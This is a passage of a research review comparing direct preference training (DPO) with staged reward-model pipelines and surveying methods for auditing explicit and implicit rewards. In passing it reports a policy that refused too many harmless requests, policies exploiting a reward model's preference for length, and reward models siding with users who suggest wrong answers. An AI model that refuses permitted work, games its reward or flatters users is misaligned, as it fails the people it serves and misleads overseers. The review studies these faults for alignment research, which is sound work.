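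The researchers then saved every answer and label from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training in the original order reproduces the online run exactly, apart from numerical noise. Training in random order did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the datasets, although it came close to the online result on Chatbot Arena. Both orders used the same answers and labels, so neither the variety of the answers and labels nor the scorer's judgement can explain the gap. The policy seems to need labels on answers it is currently likely to write. A little shuffling did no harm, so those answers don't have to come from the very latest version of the policy.

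The researchers also took pairs written by the finished online policy, had the 11-billion-parameter model label them, and trained the original policy on these pairs offline. That policy barely improved, even though both the answers and the labels were better than in the online run. A separate scorer therefore helps most when it stays available during training, and labelling one large batch in advance loses much of the benefit.

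Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh answers help most on tasks where the reference policy rarely gives the best answers. If it already gives good answers often, training on a fixed dataset can be enough. This might explain why the gap was so much larger in some experiments than in others.

### A closer comparison from 2025

The most detailed comparison of 2025 is Meta's *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often they gave the latest weights to the copy of the model that writes the answers. The copy kept its original weights in offline DPO, got new ones after every training step in online DPO, and got them every 5, 10 or 100 steps in the versions between. The team also tested GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a simpler relative of PPO that samples several answers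 to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

One set of models was trained on chat prompts and another on mathematics. In chat, Athene-RM-8B, an existing reward model, scored every answer. DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, while GRPO used the scores themselves. In mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the known solution. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard, both judged by GPT-4o, and accuracy on the Math500 problem set.

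| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

The gap between offline and online DPO is 23 points on AlpacaEval 2, far larger than any gap that Ivison and colleagues found. But it can't be evidence for explicit rewards, because the same reward model labelled the answers in both cases, so even the offline DPO policy came from a staged pipeline. The two cases differed in how recently the answers had been generated.

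Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well. When an older version of GPT-4 was the judge, online DPO also led on Arena-Hard, so their ranking depends on the judge. DPO uses only which answer scored higher, while GRPO also uses the size of the difference. That extra information made little difference, at least on these tests.

Xu, Fu and colleagues found that DPO performed far worse than PPO on programming, even with a reliable programmed reward. The mathematics result suggests that this gap may partly reflect how rarely the DPO answers were refreshed. On one of the programming datasets, their DPO runs used five programs per problem from the base model and, when none of them worked, a correct solution from the dataset. Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed the answers much more often and found no such gap, although they used a different task and a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

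The chat scores warrant caution. The online policies learned to write longer answers because the reward model scored them higher. To limit this, the researchers chose which checkpoint to keep by dividing the reward model's score by answer length on held-out prompts, so they used the reward model a second time for all the methods. They also trained on only 1,000 chat prompts and tested a single base model.

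### Comparisons from 2026

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) tests methods on HH-RLHF including DPO and a baseline called "direct reward", which, judging by its name, trains on a reward score. It reports how often each trained model beat the original Instruct version of Qwen or Gemma, excluding ties. Training started either from that Instruct model or from a version with additional supervised training.

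| Start and method | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Instruct model, then DPO | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Instruct model, then direct reward | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Supervised model, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Supervised model, then direct reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |

Direct reward scored higher than DPO in three of the four pairings and lower in the fourth. DPO produced no measurable gain from the Instruct models. From the supervised Qwen model it reached 82.0%, but supervised training alone had reached 79.0%, so DPO added only about three points. These figures come from comparisons with a shared opponent, and ties were common. For Gemma trained with DPO from the Instruct model, 507 of the 800 comparisons were ties, so its 47.1% is based on only 293 decisions.

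Other recent work compares direct methods only with each other. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proposes a variant called CPO and tests it on Llama 3 8B Instruct. CPO won 25.15% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 24.60% for DPO, and led by 3.7 points on Arena-Hard. The training data was a version of UltraFeedback whose name refers to ArmoRM, an explicit reward model. A comparison between direct methods can therefore still depend on an explicit reward model used before training.

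Shi and colleagues try to explain the older results with one rule, that the route with the better reward produces the better policy. They attribute DPO's win over PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments to a weak reward model, and PPO's wins in the other two studies to a good reward. The first explanation doesn't fit well, because PPO lost the film-review task even when trained on the true reward. The programming results of Xu, Fu and colleagues don't fit neatly either, because both methods had access to the same tests. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, the scorer with by far the best RewardBench result produced a worse policy than the scorer it was meant to improve on. The rule may still hold if "better" means better at guiding training, but then nobody can apply it until they have trained the policy.

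### What the extra stage costs

Much of the practical case for direct methods is that they need less compute. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a later model in the Tülu family, compares PPO and DPO without much tuning and reports similar average scores, with PPO slightly lower. PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (servers with several processors each), and DPO took about 4 hours on one. A developer could therefore try about 14 DPO settings with the 56 node-hours used by one PPO run. None of the comparisons above gave DPO enough extra attempts to match PPO's compute.

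Ivison and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward-model stage, the slow generation of new answers, and PPO's value model, which is an extra network that predicts expected reward.

Suppose each network has 13 billion parameters. A network that only produces outputs needs about 2 bytes per parameter, or 26 GB of memory. A network being trained needs about 16 bytes per parameter in a common set-up, or 208 GB, because training also stores gradients and the optimiser's running averages.

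| Method | Networks that learn | Fixed networks | Approximate memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Policy | Reference policy | 234 GB |
| Online DPO or GRPO with a scorer | Policy | Reference policy, reward model | 260 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference policy, reward model | 468 GB |

These figures exclude the memory for generating answers and storing intermediate results, but the value model still takes up most of PPO's extra memory. The reward model takes up only 26 GB, although a 70-billion-parameter one would need 140 GB. The common complaint that staged training takes twice the memory therefore applies mostly to PPO, and developers can avoid much of the extra memory use while keeping an explicit reward.

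Direct training on fresh answers still requires compute to generate them. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 processors for training and another 8 to generate answers, or 16 when they combined chat and mathematics. Updating the generating model's weights less often helps, because answers for several steps can be generated in parallel while training continues. DPO also needs less memory than GRPO, because it trains on only two answers per prompt rather than the whole group.

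Engineering effort is harder to measure. Lambert considers β easier to tune in DPO than in online reinforcement learning, but Lanchantin and colleagues saw DPO runs diverge suddenly and often, and had to change an optimiser setting to stabilise them. In chat, training was too unstable to use when they updated the answer-writing copy of the model only every 100 steps. A developer who moves from offline to online DPO to get better results therefore takes on some of the difficulties that offline DPO avoids.

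### How developers combine the methods

The Tulu 3 team used DPO, which needs no separate reward model, for most of its preference training. It explains that its resources were limited, that repeated experiments needed fewer resources with DPO, and that the quality of a reward model is hard to judge. It acknowledges that more tuning or computing power might have improved PPO's results. It then used PPO mainly for reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check the answer, so the reward did not have to be estimated.

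Olmo 3 Instruct follows the same order, and Mellum 2's training also relied on programmed checks. DeepSeek-V4 uses a generative reward model for tasks whose answers are hard to check. These recipes differ more in which tasks they treat as needing a learned reward than in whether they use an explicit reward at all.

Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest why the order of the stages matters. Training with the chat reward alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. When they trained on chat first and mathematics second, the model reached 54.7% on Math500 and 71.9 on AlpacaEval 2. The reverse order gave 33.3% on Math500 and 78.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and training on both together gave 57.3% and 65.6. The stages used different numbers of prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, but it fits the practice of leaving the programmed rewards until last.

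### Isolating the effect of an explicit reward

The most consistent finding across the experiments is that fresh answers improve results, even when the loss function and the labeller stay the same. Staged training also tends to beat offline DPO when both use the same human comparisons, by 0.7 points across Ivison and colleagues' benchmarks and by about six points in the controlled summarisation test. But in both studies the staged policy had fresh answers as well as a scorer, so it is still unclear how much of its advantage comes from the explicit form of the reward.

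To find out, researchers could give the same fresh answers to two different judges. One would be an explicit reward model. The other would be the implicit reward of a policy that had already gone through offline DPO on the same comparisons, with its weights then frozen. Rafailov and colleagues asked in 2023 whether a DPO policy could label new answers for itself in this way. The full experiment would cross the choice of judge with the choice of answers:

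| Answers | Original judge | Explicit reward model | Frozen implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Ordinary offline DPO | Offline DPO on new labels | Offline DPO on new labels |
| Fresh | Online DPO with true labels | Online DPO as usually run | Online DPO without an explicit reward model |

The main comparison is between the last two entries in the bottom row, which differ only in the form of the reward. None of the comparisons above includes both. The top row would show whether the scorer's labels help without fresh answers, and the first column would show how much better training could be with a perfect scorer. Using a large preference model in place of human judges, as Tang and colleagues did, would make that column affordable, though people should still judge a sample of the final answers.

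Every run would need the same starting policy, prompts, loss function, schedule for refreshing answers and tuning budget. Both judges should start from the same checkpoint, so that differences in network size or prior training don't affect the result. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) offers a framework for this kind of experiment. It trains a policy so that the difference between its implicit rewards for two answers matches the difference between their explicit rewards, and it lets researchers vary the type of reward, the source of the answers and the number of answers separately.

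The experiment would also have to be larger than most so far. If two models each win about half their comparisons with a common opponent, and researchers test each model on a separate sample of 5,000 prompts, a two-point difference in their win rates is only twice its standard error. Testing both models on the same prompts would reduce the number of prompts needed, but each method would still need several training runs, because a single run can't show how much the results vary by chance.

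## Can the reward inside a directly trained policy be inspected instead?

Anyone with a DPO policy and its reference policy can use them to score answers. Rafailov and colleagues make this point in their paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". This suggests that people who want a separate reward model for oversight could instead audit the reward that a directly trained policy already contains.

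### Computing the implicit reward

To score an answer, an auditor runs it through both models and records the probability that each gives to every token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The implicit reward is

r̂(x, y) = β · Σ [log π(token) − log π_ref(token)]

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. If β is 0.1 and the policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 5% more likely than the reference policy does, the implicit reward is about 0.49.

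Someone who can only read a model's answers can't do this calculation, and neither can someone who has the policy but not its reference. When the reference policy is missing, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets its probability to 1, so the score depends only on the policy's probability of the answer. This can badly distort the result. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the reward of C is higher than that of A by 1, but C leads by only 0.08 in the policy's log probabilities because the reference policy wrote A more often. If the reference policy had written C 10% of the time instead of 20%, C would have ranked below A with the same rewards.

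The implicit reward also leaves out β log Z(x), which is constant for each prompt. If every answer that the reference policy might give to a prompt is equally dangerous, training does not favour any of them, and their implicit rewards are all zero, just as they would be if the answers were equally good. Explicit reward models have the same limitation.

The claim that a policy contains a reward is weaker than it sounds, because it holds however the policy was trained. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves that any policy is the best policy for its own implicit reward, as long as it never gives an answer that the reference policy couldn't give. This is because reweighting the reference policy by exp(r̂/β) multiplies it by π/π_ref, which gives back π. Even a model trained to insult people has an implicit reward, and insults score well on it. The implicit reward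 is the policy's probabilities written in another form, which may or may not help an auditor.

Although the score is a sum over tokens, an auditor cannot read each token's log ratio as the reward for that token. The ratio reflects how much choosing the token improved the prospects of the whole answer, and different ways of assigning rewards to tokens can produce the same ratios. Lamparth and colleagues explain that these differences cancel over a complete answer, leaving only the constant for the prompt. Their guarantees exclude SimPO and other methods without a reference policy. Such training does not limit how extreme the log ratio becomes against a reference chosen afterwards.

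### Accuracy on unfamiliar answers

An auditor mostly wants to score answers that are not in the training data. Lin, Seto and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024). Each run used comparisons from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena or UltraFeedback. They then measured how often each model scored the preferred answer higher, on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets.

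On familiar data, the explicit model and the implicit reward were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. The implicit reward also fell behind when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, or when only the source of the answers changed.

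Lin and colleagues also ran a small training experiment comparing explicit and implicit rewards as judges, a comparison missing from the larger training experiments. They trained Gemma 2B with DPO, had it answer new prompts, and labeled the answers for further DPO training with either an explicit reward model or the policy's implicit reward. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1% after the first DPO run. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward. This suggests that the form of the reward matters for training as well as auditing, but the result comes from one small model and one benchmark.

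In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin and colleagues found larger differences. They trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and loss. They tested the reward models on held-out answers, on answers reworded without changing their meaning, and on other subjects. For models trained on UltraFeedback, the reworded answers were paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish, and the other subjects were mathematics and code. For models trained on RewardMATH, a set of mathematical solutions, the change of wording came from a different mathematics dataset, and the other subjects were chat and code. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly.

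| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out answers | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Changed wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Other subjects | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out answers | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Changed wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Other subjects | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit rewards generalize better than implicit ones to new wording, but not to new subjects. After training on chat, the implicit reward was almost 10 points better at judging mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The two studies also disagree about held-out UltraFeedback answers, where Lin and colleagues found no consistent gap. Training settings may partly explain the disagreement, since Lin and colleagues trained DPO for two passes over the data and the explicit model for one.

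A comparison of finished models supports the same conclusion as the results on wording. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 DPO model ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best explicit reward model of that size in the comparison, from the Skywork series, ranked 70.0% correctly. The two models had different training data, so the form of the reward may explain only some of the gap.

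### Why wording matters so much

Razin and colleagues trace the problem to how each update affects other answers. Suppose the answers are single words and a comparison prefers "Yes" to "No". DPO makes "Yes" more likely and "No" less likely. If the network's internal features stay fixed and training changes only its output layer, this update doesn't change the relative probability of "Sure" and "Never". Their implicit rewards therefore remain equal however long training lasts, and the model can only guess between them. An explicit reward model scores the internal features of the answer, so if the features of "Sure" resemble those of "Yes", the score of "Sure" rises too.

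With longer answers, the implicit reward can even move in the wrong direction, because making one wording more likely can take probability away from others that fit the same place. Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to score agreement higher. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly, far worse than guessing. The implicit models had learned to score the particular agreeing sentences from training higher, but with almost any other wording they scored disagreement higher.

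This experiment trained the whole network, so the effect doesn't depend on the simplified theory. Implicit rewards also differ in using the features of every token in the answer and subtracting the reference policy's log probability, but when tested, neither difference explained the gap. The paraphrase test is artificial, with only eight distinct answers to learn from. Still, an auditor who writes test answers by hand introduces new wordings, where implicit rewards are weakest.

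### What developers can examine before training

A developer can examine an explicit reward model before any policy has trained on it, but an implicit reward exists only after training, when the policy has already learned any fault in it. The developer can still catch the fault before release. Offline DPO runs are short, and the policy doesn't act on anything while it trains, so finding a fault late usually wastes one run.

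Developers also have to repair explicit and implicit rewards differently. If an explicit reward model overrates long answers, the developer can subtract a length penalty from its scores before training the policy. Subtracting the same penalty from an implicit reward corrects the scores but doesn't change the policy. To change the policy, the developer has to change the data or the loss and retrain, or train a policy against the corrected score, which makes that score an explicit reward.

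Lamparth and colleagues show that early inspection has limits. In one construction, a reward model gives equal weight to real quality and to two irrelevant features, such as length and confidence, and the developer removes the weight on length. With β equal to 1 and each feature scaled to a variance of 1, this changes the resulting policy's average quality by the negative of the correlation between length and quality in the reference policy's answers. Quality therefore rises by 0.5 if the correlation is −0.5 and falls by 0.5 if it is +0.5. The scores on a fixed set of audit answers are identical in both cases, so no test on that set can distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in it. The result also applies to corrections to a DPO policy's implicit reward.

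An auditor can do better by scoring samples from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(reward/β), which approximates what the trained policy would write. An explicit reward model is useful here because it lets the auditor do this before the policy is trained. But the estimate becomes unreliable if the trained policy would favour answers that the reference policy rarely gives, because the sample then contains few of them.

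### How closely each reward describes the policy

One clear advantage of the implicit reward is that it comes from the policy people will use. An explicit reward describes only what developers trained the policy towards, and the policy may have fallen short of that or found a way to exploit it. When an implicit reward ranks two paraphrases backwards, the auditor learns that training increased the probability of the worse answer relative to the better one, compared with the reference policy.

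This advantage isn't specific to direct training, because the same log ratio can be computed for a policy trained with PPO. At the exact optimum, the implicit and explicit rewards would differ only by a constant for each prompt, so any other difference shows where the trained policy departs from the optimum. Suppose that training on the earlier rewards of 1, 0 and 2 for A, B and C, with β at 1, ends with probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. The implicit reward of C is then only 0.22 higher than that of A, while its explicit reward is 1 higher. An auditor can make this comparison only with a staged pipeline, because a direct method has no separate explicit reward.

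A faithful description of the policy can still mislead an auditor who checks it on the wrong set of answers. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) trained models on HH-RLHF and found that as DPO moved the policy away from the reference policy, accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, while the win rate against the reference rose and then fell. In a GRPO run with a learned reward, the reward and the win rate rose together throughout the range tested, though DPO had the higher win rate while the policy was still close to the reference.

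Accuracy can rise as answers get worse. Suppose people prefer A to B, and C is a bad answer that appears in no test pair. The reference probabilities for A, B and C are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the trained policy gives 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90. With β at 1, the implicit rewards are −1.71, −3.40 and 1.50. These rewards rank the test pair correctly by a wide margin, but the policy gives the bad answer 90% of the time. An auditor who computed the implicit reward of C would see the problem at once, but would first have to think of testing C. The easiest way to find C is to sample from the policy, and anyone reading those samples would see the fault without computing a reward.

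Later training makes the reward even harder to inspect. In a model such as Olmo 3 Instruct, where reinforcement learning follows DPO, the log ratio between the final model and the model before DPO mixes the effects of both stages. To isolate what the model learned from the preferences, an auditor needs the checkpoint saved after DPO and before reinforcement learning.

### Recovering a readable reward from behaviour

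The log ratio is exact but hard to interpret, so some researchers look for a simpler reward that would explain the policy's behaviour. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what an agent does. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) was an early application of this technique to language models.

The main difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train language models to avoid toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the known reward. They then tried to recover that reward from pairs of short continuations, one from the trained model and one from the original. They assumed the reward was a weighted sum of text features, estimated a probability distribution over the weights, and narrowed that distribution with five batches of pairs.

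To test the result, they trained new policies on the recovered reward. The estimate from the first batch produced a policy that avoided toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic and breaking off abruptly. Estimates from later batches reduced toxicity about as much as the original classifier did. Accuracy alone would not have reliably revealed the first estimate's problem. In a separate test, estimates from one round and from several rounds could rank pairs about equally well but leave very different amounts of ambiguity about the weights. The method also worked less well for helpfulness, which is harder to define than toxicity. For helpfulness, the recovered reward identified the trained model's answer in only about 73% of pairs, and a model with 8 billion parameters did little better than one with 1 billion.

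*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) improved on earlier methods for detoxified models by focusing on the pairs that the recovered reward ranked wrongly or scored almost equally.

The most ambitious attempt is *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which trains a new network to score one answer from the trained model above four from the original. The score estimates the log ratio between the two models' probabilities for an answer, up to a constant for each prompt. That constant and the original model's probabilities cancel out of the calculation, so the method needs only samples of text, and outsiders who can query both models can use it.

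They tested it on Llama 2 7B policies trained with PPO against five known reward models. The reconstructed rewards agreed with the originals on 84% to 88% of pairs, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.89. Policies trained on the reconstructions won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the original policies, where 50% would mean the judge favored neither. DPO trained on the same kind of samples copied the original policy slightly better, so the separate network is slightly less accurate but provides a reward that people can inspect.

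Beigi and colleagues do this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. In a policy that had learned to write overly long responses, they identified 22 suspect features. GPT-4o's descriptions of these fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padding with lists. In a policy that refused too much, training against the suspect features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

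This is good evidence that a recovered reward can be readable and useful for repair. But finding the suspect features took 100 to 500 labelled examples of the fault, so the method helps most with problems that someone has already noticed. An average agreement of 86% also means that the recovered reward differs from the original on about one pair in seven, and an auditor who sees a strange score can't tell whether it comes from the policy or the reconstruction. All five tests used policies trained against an explicit reward. A DPO policy has no original reward model to compare with, although a developer who has the token probabilities could check the reconstruction against the exact log ratio.

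*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* applies a similar idea to human demonstrations and expresses the reward in named features of a response. These features make the reward easier to read, but the reward explains how people wrote the demonstrations, so it can't replace an audit of a trained policy.

### A reward model fitted only for auditing

A developer who prefers DPO could also fit an ordinary reward model to the same comparisons and use it only for auditing. This would restore much of what direct training gives up. The reward model would be available before the policy is trained, score new wording more reliably, and need no token probabilities from the policy or its reference.

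Such a model would mainly help audit the data. If it consistently scores long answers above better short ones, the comparisons may well favour length, and the developer can look for the cause and correct it before running DPO. The fault could also lie in how the reward model generalises, so the developer should check the comparisons before changing them.

The audit model would be much weaker evidence about the policy than the reward model in a staged pipeline, whose faults can cause faults in the policy. The audit model and the policy would be separate fits to the same data, and they can differ a great deal. The accuracy gap that Razin and colleagues found on held-out UltraFeedback answers means that, on average, the explicit and implicit models ranked at least 10.6% of the pairs differently. On the paraphrased opinions, an audit model would have ranked every pair correctly while the policy's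 own reward ranked nearly all of them backwards. A fault in the audit model might also never appear in the policy.

Neither Lin and colleagues nor Razin and colleagues tested whether an explicit reward model can predict the faults of a DPO policy trained on the same comparisons. A developer could test this by sampling answers from the policy, scoring them with both the policy's implicit reward and the explicit model, and asking people to judge the answers whose rankings differ most. The implicit reward would show which answers training had made more likely, and the explicit model would provide a second estimate of whether the comparisons justified the increase. But because both rewards were learned from the same comparisons, both could score confident mistakes highly if annotators often preferred them. People would therefore also need to judge some of the answers that the two rewards rank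 similarly.

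## What auditing a reward model can find

The audit argument for a separate reward model has three premises: developers have the model before they train the policy, people can read it, and its faults matter because the policy may learn them. The first holds in any staged pipeline. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) expresses the hope behind the other two, calling an explicit reward model "a standalone evaluator that can be audited independently of the policy". But an ordinary reward model returns one number and no explanation, so it isn't obvious what an auditor could read. Since 2025, researchers have scored enormous sets of answers, edited answers to see how the score changes, and looked inside the network. They have found faults, including some that few people would have thought to test for.

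### Scoring every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. It used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma 2 have about 256,000. Because the search covers every one-token answer, the result doesn't depend on the auditor thinking of the right answers to test.

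Two reward models from the same developer gave their highest and lowest scores to different kinds of words. The one built on Gemma scored words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope" highest, and its lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words about violence. The one built on Llama put "freedom" and "opportunity" near the top and fragments of computer code at the bottom. Both also gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups, such as "blacks" in one case and "homosexuals" in the other. The researchers suspect that the reward models learned to penalize the words themselves because they appear mainly in the rejected answers in the training data.

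The researchers compared the scores with human opinion using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. It had collected 1.8 million choices about 7,530 items. The average Kendall's τ between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, which means that, ignoring ties, they ordered about 64% of pairs the same way. Between two reward models, the average was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. "Black people" ranked around 200th in the human ranking and, on average, around 6,600th in the models' rankings.

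The site's visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures, so a reward model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. Disagreement among the reward models is harder to justify, because developers use them for the same purpose. Five ranked "Unconditional love" first, but another ranked "Sports bra" first, and another "Gödel, Escher, Bach".

The wording of the question also mattered. Many tokens scored badly as answers to both "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever", and a few noncommittal answers scored well on both. If the scores measured value, one ranking would be roughly the reverse of the other. When the question was about the best thing, nine of the ten models separated pleasant words from one another more sharply than unpleasant ones. Annotators normally pick only the better answer, and the researchers worry that this makes reward models poor at telling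 bad answers apart, which they must do to be useful in safety training.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, but the result depends partly on the test. On the "best" question, all ten models showed this effect. Pleasant words are also more common in English, and after the researchers adjusted for that, only two models still showed it. On the "worst" question, the same adjustment strengthened the effect, which held for eight models.

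The researchers also searched for longer answers using one reward model and found similar oddities, but they did not repeat their tests of framing or human agreement on longer answers. A policy seldom replies in one word, so a low score for an isolated word is a reason to test that word in ordinary sentences. It doesn't show how the reward model would score a good answer about the same group of people.

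### Values that come from the pretrained model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" led to a second study. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into those about agency, such as success and ability, and those about communion, such as family and friendship. Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium effect.

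Published reward models differ in many ways, so this comparison couldn't establish the cause. The researchers then trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. In runs on another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap, but did not close the gap between either model and a third one built on Qwen. A published pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write.

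This is unusually good evidence about where a fault comes from, because only the starting model changed. It also makes it harder to use an audit to find bad data, since an auditor who noticed a leaning towards freedom and looked for biased annotators might find none.

Direct training doesn't avoid the problem, because the split is already present in the pretrained models' probabilities. The researchers treated the log ratio between a Llama and a Gemma model as an implicit reward. The raw log ratio gave extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever produce. For example, a token with a probability of 10⁻¹² in one model and 10⁻⁸ in the other has a log ratio of 9.2. The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces that token's score to almost nothing, while a token whose probability rises from 10% to 40% still scores 0.35. As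 a check, they trained a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and the weighted score recovered those words better than the alternatives. On that score, "Freedom" ranked above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models.

An audit of a DPO policy's implicit reward could miss such a leaning. The implicit reward compares the policy with its own reference policy, so any leaning they share cancels out. An auditor would have to look at the policy's answers or compare the policy with a model from another family.

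### Testing for named faults and removing them

An auditor who suspects a fault in a reward model can write answers that differ only in the suspect property and compare their scores. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another* with four recent reward models, all strong on RewardBench 2, and an older one built on the DeBERTa network. Most of their questions had known answers, so they could distinguish a preference for a style from a preference for correct answers.

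| Suspected fault | Test | Finding | Effect of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Correct answers of about 171 and 477 words, each against a wrong one | The older model favours long answers, and several newer ones penalise them | The gap shrinks |
| Hedging | "I'm not entirely sure" added to the correct answer | Accuracy falls by 22.6% on average | The penalty shrinks |
| Position | The correct option moved around a list | Results vary by 2% to 28% | The variation shrinks in three models |
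| Agreeing with the user | The user suggests a wrong answer | The reward model sides with the user 24% to 63% of the time | Helpful agreement suffers too |
| Writing style | Reward compared with how typical the answer is of a given language model | Correlations average about 0.1 and reach 0.4 | Unsuited to this method |

The length result suggests that earlier repairs can overcorrect. Developers of the newer models had curated their data to remove the bias toward long answers, and some of those models now pick a wrong answer over a right one because the right one is long. The result on agreement is stronger than it may look, because Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that the reward model got right when the user made no suggestion.

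The finding about style is less certain. It comes from correlating the reward with how probable each answer was under one language model compared with a panel of others. The answers weren't edited to vary only their style, so part of the correlation could arise because some models write better answers. Even a correlation of 0.4 would mean that style accounts for only 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranks answers.

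Their repair works on the list of features h that the network passes to its last layer. They averaged h over examples with the property, subtracted the average over examples without it, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction p. They then replaced h with

h − (p·h)p

If the score is a weighted sum w·h of the model's activations h, removing a unit direction p from h subtracts (p·h)(w·p) from the score. Suppose p·h is 3 for a long answer and 1 for a short one, and w·p is 0.4. The long answer then loses 1.2 and the short one 0.4, which removes 0.8 of the long answer's advantage. Removing the direction also removes anything useful that lies along it. Agreeing with a user who is right looks much like agreeing with a user who is wrong, and Fein and colleagues found no direction that removed only agreement with users who are wrong.

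With the repairs combined, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The paper counts this as no material loss because the drop is well within five points, but that is a generous allowance, about the size of the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. Best-of-64 sampling is a better test because it resembles how developers use the scores. On school mathematics problems, removing the length direction cut the typical correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

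The same technique can also make a reward model worse. In a test of whether a reward model favours confident answers only when they are correct, the full repair raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model and lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. A milder version avoided the drop. So a developer has to measure a repair's effect again on each new reward model.

### Explanations tested by editing the answer

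Tests like these find only the faults that someone has named in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose behaviours to test. The model reads a prompt and two scored answers, then describes a behaviour that might account for the difference in score, such as breaking a process into ordered steps. A second language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. *RewardExplainer* uses DPO to train the first model towards explanations that have passed.

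The test used 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three explanations per pair. Between 38% and 48% of the trained explainers' explanations passed both edits, depending on the reward model and the explainer. The pass rate was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o, which had no such training, and about 20% for an older method with a fixed list of attributes. Training helped, but most explanations from even the best explainer failed at least one edit. The editor may have caused some of these failures, because it is hard to remove one behaviour from an answer without changing anything else.

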